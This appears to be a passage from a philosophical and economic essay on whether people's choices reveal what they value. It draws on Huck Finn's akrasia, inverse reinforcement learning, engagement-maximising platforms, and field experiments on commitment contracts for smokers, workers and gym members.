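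Zoë Johnson King argues that Huck's good deed must have been an accident. According to Holton, she relies on the principle that a person does something accidentally if she has no idea she is doing it. If Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, he does it by accident and deserves no credit. Holton rejects the principle, using cycling as a counterexample. To turn without skidding, a cyclist briefly turns the handlebars the opposite way, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists don't know that they do this, but they do it reliably, so it is not an accident.

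The best way to answer the charge that Huck did the right thing by luck is to look at what he responds to. Arpaly (2002) asks in *Moral Worth* why we praise some people much less than others for the same action. She and Schroeder think Huck acts for the reasons that make saving Jim right, even though he does not recognise them as moral reasons. If so, he would have acted differently had those reasons been different. Betraying Jim from a distance should be easier for Huck if he is merely squeamish, but still hard if he is responding to Jim's humanity.

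The novel provides something close to this test. In chapter 31, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is. Jim is not there to reproach him, and he only has to send it. But Huck remembers how Jim used to take his turn on watch to let him sleep, and he tears the letter up. Holton adds that Huck consistently treats Jim as an equal who deserves respect, and that Jim treats Huck the same way. Squeamishness would not explain this. But near the end of the book, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and pointless manipulation of Jim, and some philosophers think much less of him for it.

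But Holton thinks that if Huck responds to Jim in this way, he is unlikely to believe that he is simply doing wrong. Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, which gives him some reason to think that protecting Jim is good. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he added lines in which Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong and gives up trying. Holton concludes that Huck has no better judgment to act against when he lies to the men, and so is not akratic. By Holton's own definition, however, Huck is plausibly weak-willed twice, first when he abandons his promise not to tell on Jim and then when he abandons his resolution to tell.

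The published novel is harder to reconcile with this reading, because when Huck returns to the raft he says he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that Huck may mean only what his conscience calls wrong, much as Hare thought people sometimes use "ought" in inverted commas. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant. Holton answers that readers admire Huck after many pages about his friendship with Jim, so we cannot assume they would react the same way if the story were changed.

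*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* also denies that Huck's case is one of inverse akrasia. It argues that he has a moral incapacity, meaning that his sense of who he is morally leaves him without the motivation to turn Jim in. Holton finds this less plausible for Huck than for Neoptolemus, because he can easily imagine Huck turning Jim in.

Holton accepts that people often do the right thing against a mistaken better judgment, but he doubts that they often do it for moral reasons they are quite unaware of. People like to think well of themselves, he argues, so they have a motive to notice their good reasons. His doubt therefore leaves Emily's case largely unaffected. Whichever reading of Huck's case is correct, it is still a warning for anyone who wants to learn what a person values, because Huck, if asked as he got into the canoe, would have said sincerely that he ought to turn Jim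 in.

### Mary steals a pie

Huck and the unwilling addict both struggle to do what they judge they should, so we might take a person's efforts as a sign of what he really values. Yao describes someone who makes an effort to act against her judgment. Tom Sawyer dares his cousin Mary to steal a pie that Aunt Polly has left to cool. Mary knows it would be wrong, and she does not want the pie. But Tom calls her a goody-goody, so she resolves to take it. She feels guilty and afraid, takes a deep breath, dashes past the window and grabs it.

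Huck feels that he is giving in, whereas Mary has to steel herself. Yao concludes that people can be strong-willed in doing what they think they should not. She classes strength of will as an *executive virtue*, like diligence or efficiency, which helps people carry out their aims, whether good or bad. We may blame Mary and still be impressed by her determination.

The theft shows that Mary can be determined, but it is poor evidence that she values stealing or pies. It may show that she cares what Tom thinks of her, but that concern could be a passing reaction to his teasing, and we cannot tell from her effort whether it was.

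### What might tell the cases apart

Neither people's stated judgments nor their acts always show what they value most. Huck cared more about Jim than about Miss Watson's property, although his stated judgment suggested the opposite. Some smokers who light up value cigarettes more than their health, but many do not. Huck and an akratic smoker can look much alike from outside, since each says beforehand what he ought to do, fails to do it, and feels bad afterwards, so we need other evidence to distinguish them.

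One test is how well the judgment and the act each fit with the person's other concerns. Quitting chemistry fits Emily's talents and feelings, while smoking may conflict with nearly everything else a smoker cares about. But a habit can come to fit well simply because it has lasted. After twenty years, a smoker may have arranged his breaks and friendships around cigarettes. The test is also inconclusive when someone cares deeply about two things that conflict. *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning, 2015) criticises the ideal of a mind free of such conflicts.

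A person's acts can fit their feelings and principles even when their values are bad. Bennett thought that Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions of Jews, felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle. Holton finds no evidence of this sympathy, and points out that in the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler said that Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood. If Holton is right, Himmler's acts fitted his feelings as well as his principles, and they clearly show his monstrous values.

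In some cases, the stability of a motive or judgment helps show whether it speaks for the person. Huck's loyalty survives several crises, whereas a craving may pass in minutes. But the craving may return every evening for years, and a mistaken judgment can also be stable. Each time Emily reconsiders her doctorate, she concludes that she should continue. If we went by stability alone, we would side with her judgment and treat her decision to quit as a lapse.

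We could also wait to see what the person thinks later. Bennett thought his own morality could be improved, meaning it could change in ways he would later be glad of. If a smoker regrets the cigarette the next morning, or a chemist is still glad a year later that she quit, that is some evidence of what they value. But cognitive dissonance often leads people to approve of whatever they have done. Holton mentions people who committed atrocities and came to believe that what they did was right. Emily might persuade herself that she was right to quit, even if she would have been happier as a chemist. Huck has the opposite problem, since he saves Jim but never works out that slavery is wrong.

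Asking what would change a person's behaviour may help to distinguish weakness from compulsion, and it can also help to show whether the judgment or the act speaks for the person. A smoker who mainly wants time alone might stop smoking once he has a quiet room of his own. But someone may also fail to respond to a reason he cares about because he is tired or distracted.

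## Why choices alone do not reveal values

Economists usually infer what someone prefers from what he chooses. Paul Samuelson, who developed this method in the 1930s and 1940s, called it *revealed preference*. If a man buys cigarettes when he could have spent the same money on a gym membership, an economist concludes that he prefers the cigarettes.

### The case for trusting choices

It is easy to say that one values one's health, and most people know which answer a doctor hopes to hear. A smoker who buys a packet gives up money he could have spent on something else, so his purchase is harder to dismiss than his words. Choices also reflect many things that people weigh but could never put into words. A driver may not know how many minutes she would give up to avoid a steep hill, but her usual routes give a fair estimate. And an observer who relies on choices is less likely to substitute his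 own values for the smoker's.

The method has also had practical successes, which Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax much, so researchers could not observe how drivers react to a much lower one. They instead inferred drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

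In *inverse reinforcement learning*, computer scientists observe behaviour and compute a *reward function* that would explain it. The function assigns a number to each act in each situation according to how good it is. Researchers in one project fitted such a function to 110 million trips from Google Maps and reported that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Both fields assume that people choose whatever brings them the most expected reward, apart from some random variation. This is probably safe enough for drivers, who seldom regret their choice of route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation. They add that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

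### Three smokers

Suppose Amir, Ben and Colin each light a cigarette after dinner. To each of them, a cigarette is worth 6 at the time and later does harm of size *c*. Amir and Ben smoke if 6 is greater than β*c*, where β is the weight a man gives to later effects.

Amir has a β of 0.5 and a *c* of 10, while Ben has a β of 1 and a *c* of 5. Both weigh 6 against 5, so both smoke. An observer could raise the price until they stop and work out that β*c* is 5 for each of them. But their present choices depend only on this product, so the observer cannot tell whether a man cares a great deal about the harm and discounts it heavily, or cares half as much and does not discount it at all.

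Colin has a β of 1 and a *c* of 10, so he judges that the cigarette is not worth smoking. But he smokes whenever he sees a cue, such as a packet on the table, regardless of the consequences.

The table shows what each man does in four tests. In the day-ahead test, he decides today whether to have a cigarette tomorrow, and he cannot change his mind.

| Test | Amir | Ben | Colin | Pairs it separates |
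|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing now, cue present | Smokes (6 against 5) | Smokes (6 against 5) | Smokes (cue) | None |
| Choosing a day ahead, no cue present | Declines (3 against 5) | Accepts (6 against 5) | Declines (6 against 10) | Amir and Ben; Ben and Colin |
| Immediate price rise of 2, cue present | Abstains (4 against 5) | Abstains (4 against 5) | Smokes (cue) | Amir and Colin; Ben and Colin |
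| Choosing now, cue removed | Smokes (6 against 5) | Smokes (6 against 5) | Abstains (6 against 10) | Amir and Colin; Ben and Colin |

No single test separates all three men, but the day-ahead test does when combined with either the price rise or the removal of the cue.

Changing the immediate price can never distinguish Amir from Ben, since both stop smoking as soon as it rises by 1, but adding a later charge can. If smoking adds 1.5 to a bill due next month, Amir still smokes because he weighs 6 against half of 11.5, which is 5.75, while Ben stops because he weighs 6 against 6.5.

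The differences matter to anyone who wants to help the men. If we count the later harm in full, the cigarette leaves Ben better off by 1 but Amir and Colin worse off by 4. A friend who saw all three smoking and gave each a carton would help only Ben.

The tests work this well only because the example allows just three explanations. Amir's results in all four tests also fit a man who has no present bias and puts the later harm at 5. This man values a cigarette at 6 in the evening, but at only 3 when he thinks about it the day before. The later charge would distinguish him from Amir, but observers can test only the explanations they have thought of.

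### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Even if people always choose well, their choices leave some ambiguity about what they value. Suppose a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes and smokes it. Buying the packet might be worth −1 to him, smoking it 6 and throwing it away 0. Or buying it might be worth 1, smoking it 4 and throwing it away −2. On either account, buying and smoking is worth 5 in total and buying and throwing away is worth −1, so he would make the same choices about this packet. But he would buy an empty packet only on the second account, where buying has value in itself.

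*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a person's behaviour does not fully determine his rewards, even if we know how he discounts and what his acts lead to. We can move reward between earlier and later steps in certain ways and still predict the same behaviour. Researchers remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for one option. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero.

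Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption that people choose well and found a worse ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all his biases and mistakes. They also suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including at every price and with or without a cue, so the observer could learn nothing new from further tests.

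Even so, the smoker's behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can imagine a planner that produces that behaviour whatever he wants. For example, he might care only about growing tomatoes and be extremely bad at pursuing that goal.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as *Occam's razor*. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given reward function and planner. They found that some of the simplest ways of splitting a person's behaviour into the two are absurd. For the smoker, these absurd splits are as follows.

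- He wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and his planner always picks what he wants most. He has never made a mistake in his life.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does at every moment, and his planner always picks what he wants least. Everything he has ever done was a mistake.

A program for any correct split must contain enough information to generate the smoker's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour directly. Each absurd split adds only a few instructions to that direct program, so it is about as simple as a split can be.

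Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated, which would exclude these three splits. But Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide the complexity in any proportion, including equally, by using one absurd split for some situations and another for the rest.

Every sensible split of behaviour into wants and a planner also has a mirror image, which reverses both. Suppose the smoker wants to be healthy and pursues this with ordinary lapses. We could equally say that he wants to be ill and that his planner reverses his wants before acting on them. Both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, and the second takes only two extra minus signs to describe.

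To show that simplicity favours the absurd splits, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that sensible ones are more complicated. They argue for this but present it as a conjecture. A sensible split would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and despite long efforts nobody has found a simple method of deriving someone's preferences from their behaviour.

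These arguments are not very strong. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, so a sensible split between wants and habits could be complicated too and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Similar reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, because one could always describe the universe as an empty beginning followed by a law that lists everything that happens. But if real laws generate the same events from a shorter description, the real laws are the simpler explanation. A person's actual wants and habits might likewise provide the shortest description of what he does.

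The mirror image is harder to dismiss. Its minus signs make it slightly longer, but the difference is tiny and could depend on the programming language, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a smoker wants to be healthy or ill.

Looking inside a person might help show which goal led to a choice, but only if we can tell what the parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the tens. In this hand the two goals are opposites, yet each leads to the same act. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to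 see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would still need to know that a variable with a name such as "board" stood for the cards on the table. With a human brain, we would have to work out for ourselves what each part represents.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge one another. Most of us would assume, for instance, that a man who coughs every morning and says he wants to stop smoking does not want lung disease.

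Later researchers have largely accepted that some such assumptions are necessary. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result and adds that methods based on behaviour alone can fail badly if their model of how people choose is even slightly inaccurate.

### When the observer knows how someone discounts

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how much an observer could learn about people's values from their choices, given unlimited data and an accurate model of how they discount the future.

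They give the example of a woman who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third.

Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10, or 1, so it beats going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15, or −1, so going home is better. What she does depends on how she handles this reversal. If she is *resolute*, she keeps to her original plan and exercises. If she is *naive*, she buys the membership and then goes home. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she would go home and never buys the membership. So a woman who never joins a gym may want to be fit just as much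 as one who exercises there.

Now suppose the observer knows that she is naive and exactly how she discounts. He sees her buy the membership and go home. He could still confuse her with another naive woman who discounts in the same way but wants quite different things. The other woman enjoys joining things, so buying a membership is worth 1 to her. Exercising is worth −1, and she gets no benefit from it. For both women, buying beats going home by 1 at the desk, and exercising is worse than going home by 1 at the gym.

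Skalse and Abate assume that people choose with some randomness and make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The gaps in value between options are the same for both women, so they would make mistakes equally often, and counting the mistakes would not help tell them apart.

But without discounting, the first woman would gain 13 from joining and exercising. The second would do best to join and go home. A friend who wanted to help them act on what they value would have to give them opposite advice.

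We could tell these two apart by offering each a membership at a gym that has closed, which only the woman who enjoys joining would buy. But Skalse and Abate prove that the same kind of ambiguity arises in almost any environment where a person's acts affect what happens next. Whatever a person who discounts non-exponentially wants, some other set of wants would produce the same behaviour in her, but the two sets would call for different behaviour from a consistent, exponential discounter. The proof covers only situations that end after a limited number of steps, and Skalse and Abate do not consider other departures from the standard model, such as unusual attitudes to risk.

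### When a platform treats use as benefit

Online platforms infer what users want from what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to the host of a party who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest obviously likes chips, which is a reason to refill the bowl, but may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

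In their model, a user sees items such as videos one after another. A reflective part of the user, *system 2*, decides whether to visit the platform. An impulsive part, *system 1*, sometimes carries the user on to the next item before system 2 can decide whether to leave. The result depends on four quantities.

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
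- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on automatically.

For a user who visits, the expected results are

benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

number of items = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the time while system 2 is interested, and the second covers the extra time system 1 keeps the user there. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the user away altogether.

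Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses items that are harder to stop watching.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The user watches more and more as the benefit shrinks, then abruptly quits. Use peaks at 15 items when *p* is about 0.91, where the benefit has fallen to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when a platform makes its content more compelling but no better.

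They deliberately assume that the platform wants only to help its users, so the harm comes from treating longer visits as a sign of greater benefit, not from a desire for profit. That inference would be reasonable if system 1 played no part. For example, if *p* stayed at 0 and better content raised *q* from 0.8 to about 0.89, visits would also grow from five items to nine, but the benefit would rise from 10 to 18. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell this improvement from the change in the table that reduces the benefit to 6.

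In the model, compelling content can benefit users. If the items that appeal most to system 1 are also more valuable to system 2, use and benefit may both rise at first as the platform makes its content more compelling. Beyond some point, use may keep rising while benefit falls.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that platforms are especially likely to go too far because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. An algorithm that learns to predict clicks will therefore mostly learn what provokes such reactions. It then shows people more of it and learns from their responses. This account of how the problem could grow is plausible, but Lerman offers it as a research framework and does not test it.

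Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption. It is reasonable when someone is eating potato chips, but it would give the wrong answer for Huckleberry Finn, whose reflective judgment was that he should turn Jim in. If we accept the assumption, a user's decision to stay away from the platform is better evidence of what he wants than another hour of watching, because in the model system 2 alone decides whether to visit.

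### Setting some choices aside

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare by their choices without trusting every choice. They begin with a cautious rule that counts one option as better for a person than another only if he never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances.

At the original price, Ben chooses to smoke in every test, so by the rule, smoking is better for him. Amir smokes in the evening but declines a cigarette the day before, and Colin's choice depends on whether he sees a cue. The rule therefore doesn't determine what is better for Amir or Colin, the two men who might need help.

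To get an answer, Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices that a person made under compromised conditions, for example when he misunderstood his options, failed to notice something important or wrongly predicted the consequences. In earlier work on addiction, they had proposed that cues can cause mistakes by disrupting how people make decisions. If seeing a packet of cigarettes on the table disrupts Colin's decisions in this way, we can ignore what he does when he sees it and look at his other choices, which all favour not smoking.

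A record of choices does not show which ones to ignore. Everything Amir does is consistent both with preferring to smoke and with preferring not to. We will conclude that he prefers not to smoke if we set aside his evening choices, and that he prefers to smoke if we set aside the choice he makes a day ahead.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that we need other evidence, and look for it in psychology and neuroscience. That evidence could help with Colin. If seeing a packet makes him want a cigarette more without making him like it more, as the sound did with Wyvell's rats and sugar, we have some reason to distrust what he does then. Amir's case is harder, because he may see his options clearly in the evening and simply give less weight to the future. We can call this a malfunction only if we have already decided how much weight he ought to give it.

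Choices made calmly in advance can also be mistaken. A smoker who decides after his morning cigarette to go without one in the evening may underestimate his later craving, as work by Badger and colleagues suggests. By Bernheim and Rangel's own standard, such an error would be a reason to set aside his morning choice and keep the evening one.

Choices that look impulsive may be the ones that show what a person values. An economist who excluded impulsive choices would discard Emily's one decision to leave her doctorate and count every earlier decision to stay as evidence that she wanted to be a chemist.

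## What experiments add to observed choices

Of the three smokers, only Ben has no reason to restrict his own later choices. Amir might agree a day ahead to a fine of 2 for smoking, which would be enough to stop him that evening. A fine would not stop Colin, but he might pay someone to take the packet off the table.

Economists offer people commitment devices, such as a fine for giving in to temptation, and see who accepts them. Acceptance is evidence against Becker and Murphy's model, in which nobody needs protection from their own later choices. Refusal is weaker evidence, because people who don't foresee their own lapses would also see no need for a fine.

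### Smokers who staked their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a commitment contract with 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back. If they failed or did not take the test, the bank gave the money to charity. Eighty-three people, or 11 per cent of those offered the account, signed up. They staked about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

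Two thirds of those who signed failed to quit. But when the bank gave surprise tests six months after the contracts ended, the smokers it had offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The estimate depends on what one assumes about people who did not take the test. Only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed. Giné and colleagues compared everyone offered the contract, including those who turned it down, with the control group, because people who sign are probably already keener to quit.

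The money at stake may not explain the whole difference. In the town where the bank made most of its offers, 49 people signed, and only 9 of them passed the surprise test. If we count everyone who missed the test as a smoker, the group that received the offer had about 15 more non-smokers than we would expect from the control group, so at least six of those extra non-smokers must never have signed. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract may have led some people to try to quit. The difference in that town could also be due to chance, since by this count it was not statistically significant.

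Most of the smokers who signed also had a bank employee visit them every week to collect deposits. About 12 per cent signed when the offer included these visits, compared with 4 per cent when smokers had to go to a branch. The visits were convenient, but they may also have made smokers feel watched. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits.

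### Choosing to be paid less

In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) let 102 workers at an Indian data-entry firm choose worse terms of pay. The normal rate was 0.03 rupees for each correct entry. On randomly selected days, workers could set themselves a target, and if they missed it, the firm paid only half the normal rate for everything they entered that day. There was no bonus for reaching the target, so setting one could benefit workers only by making them work harder. Workers still set a target 36 per cent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that doing so increased output by 6 per cent, about as much as raising the normal rate by 18 per cent.

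The firm also assigned workers to different paydays at random. Output was 8 per cent higher on paydays than at the beginning of the weekly pay cycle. An exponential discounter would behave like this only if she discounted by about 4 per cent a day, which would make money due in a year worth less than a millionth of its face value to her. Workers with above-average payday effects were 49 per cent more likely to set targets, and this link grew stronger with experience. We would expect this if the same impatience caused both the payday effect and the target-setting, and some workers gradually learned that targets helped them.

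Workers set demanding targets as often in the morning, when work was about to start, as they did the evening before. If they discount hyperbolically, they should be more willing to set them the evening before. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers preferred to wait until they knew how slow the computer network was that day and whether their bus had been late. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did set more targets the evening before. This explanation is reasonable, but Kaur and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the results.

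Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, went further by offering people a commitment that was certain to cost them money. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai visited an office every day and took a breath test. Some could choose how the office would pay them for the following week, either 120 rupees a visit when they were sober and 60 when they were not, or a flat amount per visit. About half preferred the first option to a flat 120 rupees, and about a third preferred it even to a flat 150. These men gave up at least 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of what they earned in a day.

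Drivers who received the sobriety payments, or could choose them, were 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober than those who got a flat payment regardless. But they mostly shifted their drinking to later in the day. They had only about 0.3 fewer drinks a day than the control group, which averaged 5.65, and this difference could easily have been due to chance. Many drivers told the researchers that they wanted to drink less, but their choice of payment shows only that some of them wanted help to stay sober until they had been to the office.

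Drivers with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to choose the sobriety payments. Perhaps the alcohol made them care less about the coming week, or they may have been drinking so regularly during the day that they had little hope of earning the 120 rupees. Bernheim and Rangel would have grounds for setting the choice aside if alcohol affected it, but not if the drivers were making a realistic forecast.

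People elsewhere have usually been less willing to pay for commitment. In one experiment Schilbach cites, 59 per cent of American students accepted a commitment when it was free, but only 9 per cent did when it cost 25 cents. The drivers may have been more willing because most knew from many years of drinking what it did to them.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

A person may accept a commitment contract without wanting what it enforces. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) gave 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Forty-nine per cent chose the conditional payment, compared with 64 per cent when the threshold was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

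Carrera and colleagues also offered the members $80 if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the threshold, between 27 and 34 per cent chose this over an unconditional $80. About half the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. At each threshold, people who accepted one contract were more likely to accept its opposite, though nobody can need help both to reach 12 visits and to stay below 12. Accepting both kinds of contract can make sense when the thresholds differ, since someone who wanted to go about ten times a month might accept a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 16.

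Carrera and colleagues checked whether members had confused the two contracts or were not taking the choices seriously, and found that neither explained the pattern. They propose that many people find it hard to judge what such a contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to say yes. They also told some members how often those members had actually been to the gym, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. These members were less likely to accept contracts to go more, presumably because they now saw that they might fail and lose the $80. They had reason to worry, since Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting these contracts left people $8 to $19 worse off on average.

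People can also choose commitments that are too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Those who received the offer saved much more on average, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. They may have set their penalties too low, in which case their defaults do not show that they never wanted to save.

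The gym results make it risky to assume that everyone who accepts a commitment is struggling with temptation. They count less against the two Indian experiments, although neither tested for confusion by offering contracts in the opposite direction. Random mistakes would not explain why the data-entry workers who set targets were also the ones who sped up before payday. The rickshaw drivers chose three times in two weeks, and the share who chose the sobriety payments if anything rose slightly, even after they had had time to notice what it cost them. Schilbach admits that some drivers may have been trying to make a good impression, but points out that they had to give up a good deal of money to do so.

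### Measuring the gap

Carrera and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: how people want to behave in future, how they expect to behave, and how they actually behave. All three are the same for someone with consistent preferences. Someone who is fully aware of his self-control problem correctly predicts that he will not do what he wants. If he is only partly aware of the problem, all three differ.

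Carrera and colleagues measured what gym members wanted by asking how much they would pay for a larger reward per visit. Suppose a woman expects to go 8 times, so an extra dollar a visit would bring her about $8. The larger reward may also get her to go slightly more often, but if she already goes as often as she thinks worthwhile, the additional visits are worth almost nothing to her. If she would pay $11 for the larger reward, the other $3 is presumably what getting herself to go more is worth to her.

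By this measure, members valued each extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. They also overestimated how often they would go. Carrera and colleagues infer an average β of 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84, so they knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. These estimates were almost unrelated to who accepted the contracts, so the contracts were a poor way to identify people with self-control problems, even though such problems were common.

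Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a similar combination of evidence in their experiment on social media. Payments for using social media less showed how strongly people responded to incentives. The limits people set on their own screen time showed how much less they wanted to use it, and their predictions showed how well they foresaw their own use. The researchers fitted a model to this evidence and used it to calculate how much people would use social media without temptation. They concluded that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use.

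This 31 per cent is calculated rather than directly observed, and it could be wrong. Some people may have set limits because an experimenter gave them a tool to do so, just as some gym members may have accepted contracts because someone offered them. The calculation also assumes that what people want in advance is what they really want. But a woman who limits herself to twenty minutes a day and then spends an hour talking to her sister may have set the limit too low.

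### What people say, and how happy they are

Researchers can also ask people what they want. Nearly three quarters of the smokers offered the Philippine bank's contract said they wanted to stop smoking at some time in their lives, and 18 per cent said they wanted to stop now. Only about one in six of the latter signed the contract. Some may have been telling the bank's representative what she hoped to hear, while others may have had no money to spare or thought they could quit without help. The smokers' answers, together with details such as age and how much they smoked, explained only about a tenth of the variation in who signed.

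Their forecasts were also much too optimistic. In the control group, 55 per cent said they would quit within six months, but a year later at most 15 per cent passed the test. This does not mean that they were lying about wanting to quit, since a person can sincerely want to do something and still misjudge whether he will do it. The American high school seniors in Gruber and Köszegi's data were similarly wrong about whether they would still be smoking in five years.

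Becker and Murphy's model allows a smoker to wish he had never started, so regret about tonight's cigarette is better evidence against it, particularly if he felt the regret as he lit up. The data-entry workers described a similarly immediate failing. Kaur and colleagues asked 70 of them at the end of the experiment, and 76 per cent agreed that on some days they did not work as hard as they would like to, while 73 per cent said that rules against being absent would help them come to work more often.

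General questions about happiness avoid some of these difficulties because they give people no particular reason to think of cigarettes. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2005) compared answers to such questions in the United States and Canada with changes in cigarette taxes. According to Becker and Murphy, a tax can only make a smoker worse off, since it raises the price of something he has good reason to buy. But if he has a self-control problem, the tax may help him do what he had planned.

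Gruber and Mullainathan predicted who was likely to smoke from people's other characteristics, because comparing smokers before and after a tax increase would have left out those who quit. In both countries, higher taxes made the likely smokers happier relative to everyone else.

This is striking evidence against Becker and Murphy, but Rees-Jones and Rozema's later work raises the possibility that other measures US states took against smoking at the same time helped smokers as much as the tax did. Also, not everyone values happiness above all else. A novelist, for example, may be happier in the years when she isn't writing and still be glad she wrote her books.

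### Being wrong about one's reasons

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that people often don't know what drives their choices. In their study, 50 people who regularly handle work email looked at pairs of imaginary messages and chose which message in each pair they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to. The messages varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered.

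On average, participants ranked urgency first. But across their 750 choices, urgency had no overall effect, and they clearly preferred help with replies that would take more effort. They mentioned urgency about 20 per cent of the time when explaining each choice as they made it, but 66 per cent of them mentioned it when looking back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent messages are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

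The mistake may be smaller than this suggests. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they considered the two almost equally important. Lai and colleagues then tested how well a simple rule based on these rankings predicted the choices. It was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for a rule based on the choices themselves. But the first rule exaggerated the tiny difference between the ranks by giving urgency a weight of 40 per cent and effort only 30. The comparison also favoured the second rule unfairly, because Lai and colleagues derived its weights from the same choices it predicted. Urgency may also have made people want help with routine messages and avoid it with unusual ones, so that the effects cancelled out. The results suggest this, although the sample was too small to be sure.

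Even if people are often wrong about why they choose something, they may still know what they want. The participants could reliably want help with difficult replies while misunderstanding why they wanted it. Likewise, a smoker may be right that he would like to stop, but think he smokes because of stress when he smokes because the packet is on the table. His mistake matters mainly when we try to help him, because putting the packet in a drawer would do him more good than a course in managing stress.

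### When the evidence agrees

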